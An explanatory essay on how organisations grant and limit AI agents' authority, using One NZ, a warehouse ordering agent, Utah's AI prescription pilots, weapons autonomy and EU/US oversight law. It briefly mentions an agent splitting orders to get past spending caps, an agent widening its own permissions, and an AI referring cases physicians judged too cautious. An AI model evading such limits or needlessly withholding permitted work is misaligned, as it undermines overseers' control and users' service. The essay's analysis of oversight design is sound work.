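The main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company that had more than 50 AI agents early in 2026. At One NZ, choosing the audience for a marketing campaign is a routine decision, upgrading a customer's plan is a consequential one, and balancing demand and capacity across the network is a strategic one. Its leaders also decided that the company must never give a customer a wrong price. Even if an agent passes every test, it could still make a mistake later, so the safest way to keep such a rule is to have ordinary software copy each price from the official list.

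The matrix draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The interviews are evidence of how managers think about delegation, but MIT CISR doesn't compare companies that use the matrix with companies that don't.

During a port strike, the matrix misclassifies the warehouse's paper order as routine, because the stock records still point to a clear answer even though that answer is now wrong. The matrix also doesn't account for whether people or machines perform better at a task. Predicting a hurricane's path is ambiguous and risky, so it falls in the box where people lead, even though DeepMind's model has predicted paths more accurately than the specialists.

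Another approach looks at what is at stake and whether anyone can undo the decision. MIT CISR folds reversibility into risk, while Tomašev and colleagues treat it as a property of its own. Keeping it separate is useful because the right to undo a decision helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose a wrong order costs £10,000, but the company can cancel it within two days for £200. If it notices 90% of wrong orders in time, the average loss is

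0.9 × £200 + 0.1 × £10,000 = £1,180.

If it notices only 20%, the average loss is £8,040, although the contract is the same.

Giving people the high-stakes, irreversible decisions and software the small, reversible ones can fail in both kinds of case. This rule would leave the last seconds of a dive to the pilot because a crash can't be undone, but the pilot may be unconscious, which is why fighter jets have the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The rule would also let software make each of Knight Capital's trades because each was small and easy to reverse, but 4 million of them together lost the firm over $460 million.

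*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay for the US National Defense University, sorts systems into five levels by how independently they act and matches each level with a form of human engagement. At level 1, the system gathers data and makes recommendations, which a person must check. At level 3, it carries out limited tasks, so there must be fixed points where people review its work and can intervene. At level 5, it adapts and acts by itself in complex environments, and people can control it only through testing beforehand and limits in military doctrine.

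Annett and Giordano argue that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not only because autonomy increases. They want more human involvement when risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. Their model gives no clear answer when both conditions hold, as when a missile is approaching a city. It also takes little account of the task itself. Auto GCAS would score near the top for autonomy because it acts alone, though it can do only one thing. A level 2 system that ranks a commander's options may have more influence over what happens.

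The essay doesn't test its safeguards, and the required reviews may achieve little. In Anthropic's experiment, people who had to approve each command stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous ones.

Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* starts from the idea that no machine is autonomous everywhere, because its ability to keep working, act unaided and govern itself is small compared with the variety of conditions it could meet. Schraagen separates "platform autonomy", what a weapon does by itself once it is running, from "mission autonomy", which covers what it should do and within which constraints. People keep control of mission autonomy, often with hundreds of them involved over months of planning.

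The Phalanx gun on warships is an example of bounded autonomy. Engineers developed it in the 1970s without AI. Once a person switches it on, it fires at anything whose speed and angle of approach fall within limits set by operators. It will also destroy a friendly target that falls within those limits. Classifying a machine as having bounded autonomy depends on who set its limits, so the category misclassifies a machine whose limits people chose carefully for conditions that no longer hold. The category is also hard to apply to a general-purpose software agent, because nobody can list everything such an agent might do.

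Schraagen doubts machines in open environments partly because self-driving cars in 2023 seemed far from coping with the eye contact and informal signals that drivers use. Waymo's record on city streets has made much of that argument outdated, but its cars' trouble with police officers on freeways supports the rest.

Reversibility is the best starting point for deciding how much authority to give the warehouse's new agent, because the company can check whether an action is reversible before it has any results. The agent could place orders that the company can cancel, but it could only draft emails, not send them. Once results come in, the company should use measured error rates instead of the manager's first guess.

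### Authority that changes with conditions

A company can also make an agent's authority depend on what is happening. The simplest way is to limit what it can spend. A cap on each order isn't enough, because an agent can split a large order into small ones, so the company also needs a cap on the total. If the daily cap is £20,000 and mistakes take 12 days to show, the agent could spend

12 × £20,000 = £240,000

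on wrong orders before anyone finds out. A manager who can afford to lose only £60,000 has to lower the cap to £5,000 or find a way to see mistakes within three days.

An expiry date ends the agent's authority unless somebody renews it. Without one, the agent keeps its authority until somebody revokes it, even if the person who granted it has left the company. Renewal should depend on recent results, or it will become another prompt that people approve without reading. The choice of date also matters, because if the authority expires during a strike, the buyer has to take over every order at once.

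A trigger narrows the agent's authority when the agent's inputs look unfamiliar. For example, if deliveries normally take four to six days, the company could halve the agent's spending cap once the average passes eight. The trigger should use facts like delivery times as well as the agent's stated confidence.

Most alarms from such a trigger may be false. Suppose conditions are abnormal on 1 day in 100, and the trigger fires on 90% of abnormal days and 2% of normal ones. In 1,000 days it fires on 9 abnormal days and about 20 normal ones, so only about 31% of its alarms are real. A buyer who is called for every alarm will soon learn to ignore them. If an alarm instead only halves the spending cap until the next day, false alarms do little harm and nobody has to respond.

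Authority should narrow automatically but widen only when a person approves it, because narrowing it by mistake delays some orders, while widening it by mistake can let through a large loss. Using different thresholds for narrowing and restoring authority also helps keep it from changing every morning. For example, if the agent's cap falls when deliveries take more than eight days, the company might restore it only after two weeks of deliveries in under six days.

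### When a trigger calls for help

Many triggers transfer the decision to a person, and they tend to do so when that person is busiest, as in San Francisco's power cut or when a port strike sends the buyer 300 doubtful orders in a day. Schraagen adds that sudden transfers of control are known to surprise the people who receive them. Schraagen therefore thinks it isn't enough to say that people should exercise judgement, because they may have lost the skill, as Bainbridge warned.

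One remedy is to stop safely and wait. This works for paper orders while stock remains on the shelf, so the reserve of 60 cartons also gives people a day and a half to think. It fails when waiting does harm, or when many machines stop in one another's way. A company should therefore work out how long each kind of decision can wait.

The other remedy is reserve staff. At five minutes an order, one person can review 48 orders in four hours, so 300 orders need seven people. The company is unlikely to keep six spare buyers, but it could train six people from other departments and have each place orders by hand for one day a month. At £200 a day, this costs

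6 × 12 × £200 = £14,400 a year.

If the reserve prevented a loss of £84,000, as in the earlier strike example, it would pay for itself as long as strikes came at least once every six years or so. The monthly practice matters as much as the number of people, because reserve staff who have never placed an order would only add to the confusion.

Combining the two remedies is cheaper. Suppose 40 of the 300 orders account for most of the money. The agent could place small, cancellable orders for the other 260, and the buyer could review the 40 in 3 hours and 20 minutes without any help.

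### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah began testing whether an AI can renew prescriptions. The health technology company Doctronic runs the system under a state programme that temporarily waives certain rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, both sides signed it in October 2025.

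The agreement uses most of the limits described above. The AI can renew prescriptions only for drugs on a list of 192, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The list leaves out controlled substances, and Doctronic chose to leave out injections. The permission lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once, by up to 12 months. Either side can end it at any time.

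A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photograph with records in Surescripts, a national prescription network, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. Complex cases and conflicting answers also go to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can request a physician themselves.

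Physicians check fewer of the AI's decisions as the pilot proceeds. In October 2026 Utah approved a similar arrangement for Nolla Health, whose AI writes first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports:

| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Physician checks every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
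| Physician checks every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Physician checks a monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |

If the first 250 patients had no dangerous renewals, the upper bound on the rate of such renewals would be about 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without one, it would be 0.24%. That may be acceptable for an allergy tablet, but Doctronic's list also includes blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeat, where a mistake can be far more serious. A company could set separate stages for the riskier drugs, so that a system doesn't gain authority to renew them based on 250 easy cases.

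The monthly sample is a weak way to find rare mistakes. Suppose the system renews 5,000 prescriptions a month and 5 of them are dangerous. A 10% sample has a

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

chance of including even one of them, and a 5% sample has a 23% chance. Choosing more cases from the riskier drugs would find more mistakes for the same amount of work.

### What the first results show

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals too cautious. Overall, the physicians agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases.

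Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports a higher figure, 97%, for the share of recommended renewals that either the first physician or a second one found appropriate. But the second physician reviewed only cases that the first hadn't approved, so the second review could only raise the figure. To learn how often the first physician approved an inappropriate renewal, someone would also have to recheck a sample of the approvals.

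The reviewers worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and they judged each case on the information that the AI had collected, so they couldn't notice a kidney problem that the AI never asked about. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, later listed better use of records and an independent evaluation among the improvements. It also reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging, though two physicians with the same incomplete information can agree and both be wrong.

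After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit. The pilot was still in its first stage after seven months, so the state hadn't widened the AI's authority merely because time had passed. However, the agreement lists what to measure at each stage without setting a pass mark, so officials could decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results.

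Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more of the cases it refers too cautiously. If the system approved all of them, about 11% of its renewals would be of a kind it had never approved before, and the earlier results would provide little evidence about them. The state says it isn't rushing to make the system less cautious. When the system does become less cautious, those cases should go back to the first stage.

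The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That was a good answer for the first stage, but the board was mainly concerned about the later ones. The state has since set up a working group with the board and removed two drugs from the list. Nolla met the board before its pilot began, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews.

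### What people want to keep

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas of life and said how much of it an AI should do if it could do all of it. In 15% of the 2,601 answers, people wanted the AI to do the whole task, and in 16% they wanted it to do none of it. On a scale from 0 to 4, the averages were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), lower for physical health (1.95), and lowest for mental health (1.51), where 32% of people wanted no AI at all.

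People wanted the AI to do more if they trusted it more, and less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Some people would therefore keep a task even if a machine did it perfectly. Concern about privacy made no clear difference after the researchers accounted for the other factors.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep oversight or the final say. Their evidence that people want to keep this control is thin. In the study, people described in their own words how the AI should do a task. In 48% of the answers, they asked it to act or produce the result itself, and they explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision in only 8.8%. Some people may have taken their own approval for granted, since the question was about the AI's part.

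Broad categories also hide differences between tasks. Communication had the largest share of answers in favour of full automation, at 25%, but the students in Pochampally and colleagues' experiment most wanted the agent to need approval when it was emailing a professor. A company that relies on surveys should therefore ask about the particular action. It should also ask the people a decision affects, because Wheeler and colleagues' respondents were mostly judging tasks from their own lives. A patient may be happy to let software renew a prescription but object to it deciding who gets a hospital bed.

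### Whether some authority should be off limits

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) argues for a ban on full autonomy that no test result could lift. It defines full autonomy as the ability to develop one's own objectives without responsible human oversight. A system that adapts to its surroundings while pursuing a goal that people set is one level below, so the ban wouldn't affect Auto GCAS, Waymo's taxis or Utah's prescription software. The paper is stricter about weapons, which it considers dangerous even at the lower level if nobody oversees them.

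One of their reasons, taken from work by Mitchell and colleagues, is that risk rises with autonomy. Autonomy does increase the worst harm a given machine can do, since an agent with a company card can lose more money than one without. But it doesn't always increase the expected harm. Auto GCAS makes flying safer because it can act without the pilot, and Anthropic's automatic checks stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

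The argument from responsibility has two versions. In the first, somebody must answer for the result, which an organisation can arrange without having a person make each decision. At One NZ, for example, no agent goes into use without a named owner who is accountable for its results. In the second, a person must make the decision because a machine, however accurate, can't take responsibility for it. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that physicians "must remain responsible for clinical decisions".

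Utah's pilot shows that a person's name on a decision is a poor test of whether anyone is responsible for it. Each renewal names a physician, but the state has agreed not to discipline that physician merely for being named. Injured patients can still sue Doctronic, which says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello says it is unclear whether the company carries the responsibility that a signing doctor normally would, because the courts haven't yet had to decide.

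Opponents of a ban point to the harm it would leave in place. If people had driven the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars covered, there would have been about 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths, based on the company's figures. Riesen made a similar moral case in 2022 for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues reply that Riesen doesn't explain whose laws these are or how anyone would confirm the reliability. The second objection is stronger because an army can't collect a long record for a war that hasn't started, as Waymo has for the streets where it drives.

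The choice between a ban and case-by-case approval depends on how good the approvals would be. Suppose organisations make 100 proposals to delegate a kind of decision. Sixty would each gain £1 million, and 40 would each lose £5 million. If reviewers approve 90% of the good proposals and stop 80% of the bad ones, the result is

54 × £1 million − 8 × £5 million = £14 million.

If pressure from competitors leads them to stop only 60% of the bad ones, 16 get through and the result is a loss of £26 million. A ban would then be better, even though most of the proposals are good.

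Fixed limits therefore make the most sense where reviewers face strong pressure to approve, where nobody can test the system in realistic conditions, and where one mistake could be catastrophic. Launching nuclear weapons meets all three conditions. Letting an agent widen its own permissions may also meet them, since that would remove every other limit. Renewing a prescription for an allergy tablet meets none of them, though someone who believes only physicians should prescribe would still object to automating it.

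### What the law requires of a supervisor

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. The supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't cover military systems.

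As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies need to check which date now applies to their system.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU data protection law that has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. For contracts and consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. European regulators say that the article still applies when human review is only a token step, and that the reviewer needs the authority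 and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

The article still gives companies a reason to add a reviewer, because its restriction doesn't apply to decisions with real human involvement. That reviewer may make the decisions less accurate, as the experiments on human review found.

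US military policy is looser about when people must be involved. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. As Schraagen notes, the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself, whether or not an operator can override it. Much of the required judgement comes earlier, through realistic testing and, for some weapons, senior officials' approval before development and again before use. The operator of a battery like the Patriots of 2003 could have the power to stop it but too little time or information to use that power well.

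None of these laws sets a minimum share of mistakes that a supervisor must catch. A company can measure the share its buyer catches by planting wrong orders among the real ones and counting how many the buyer stops. If the buyer stops 14 out of 100, the company needs another safeguard for the mistakes the buyer misses, even though a person is reviewing the orders.
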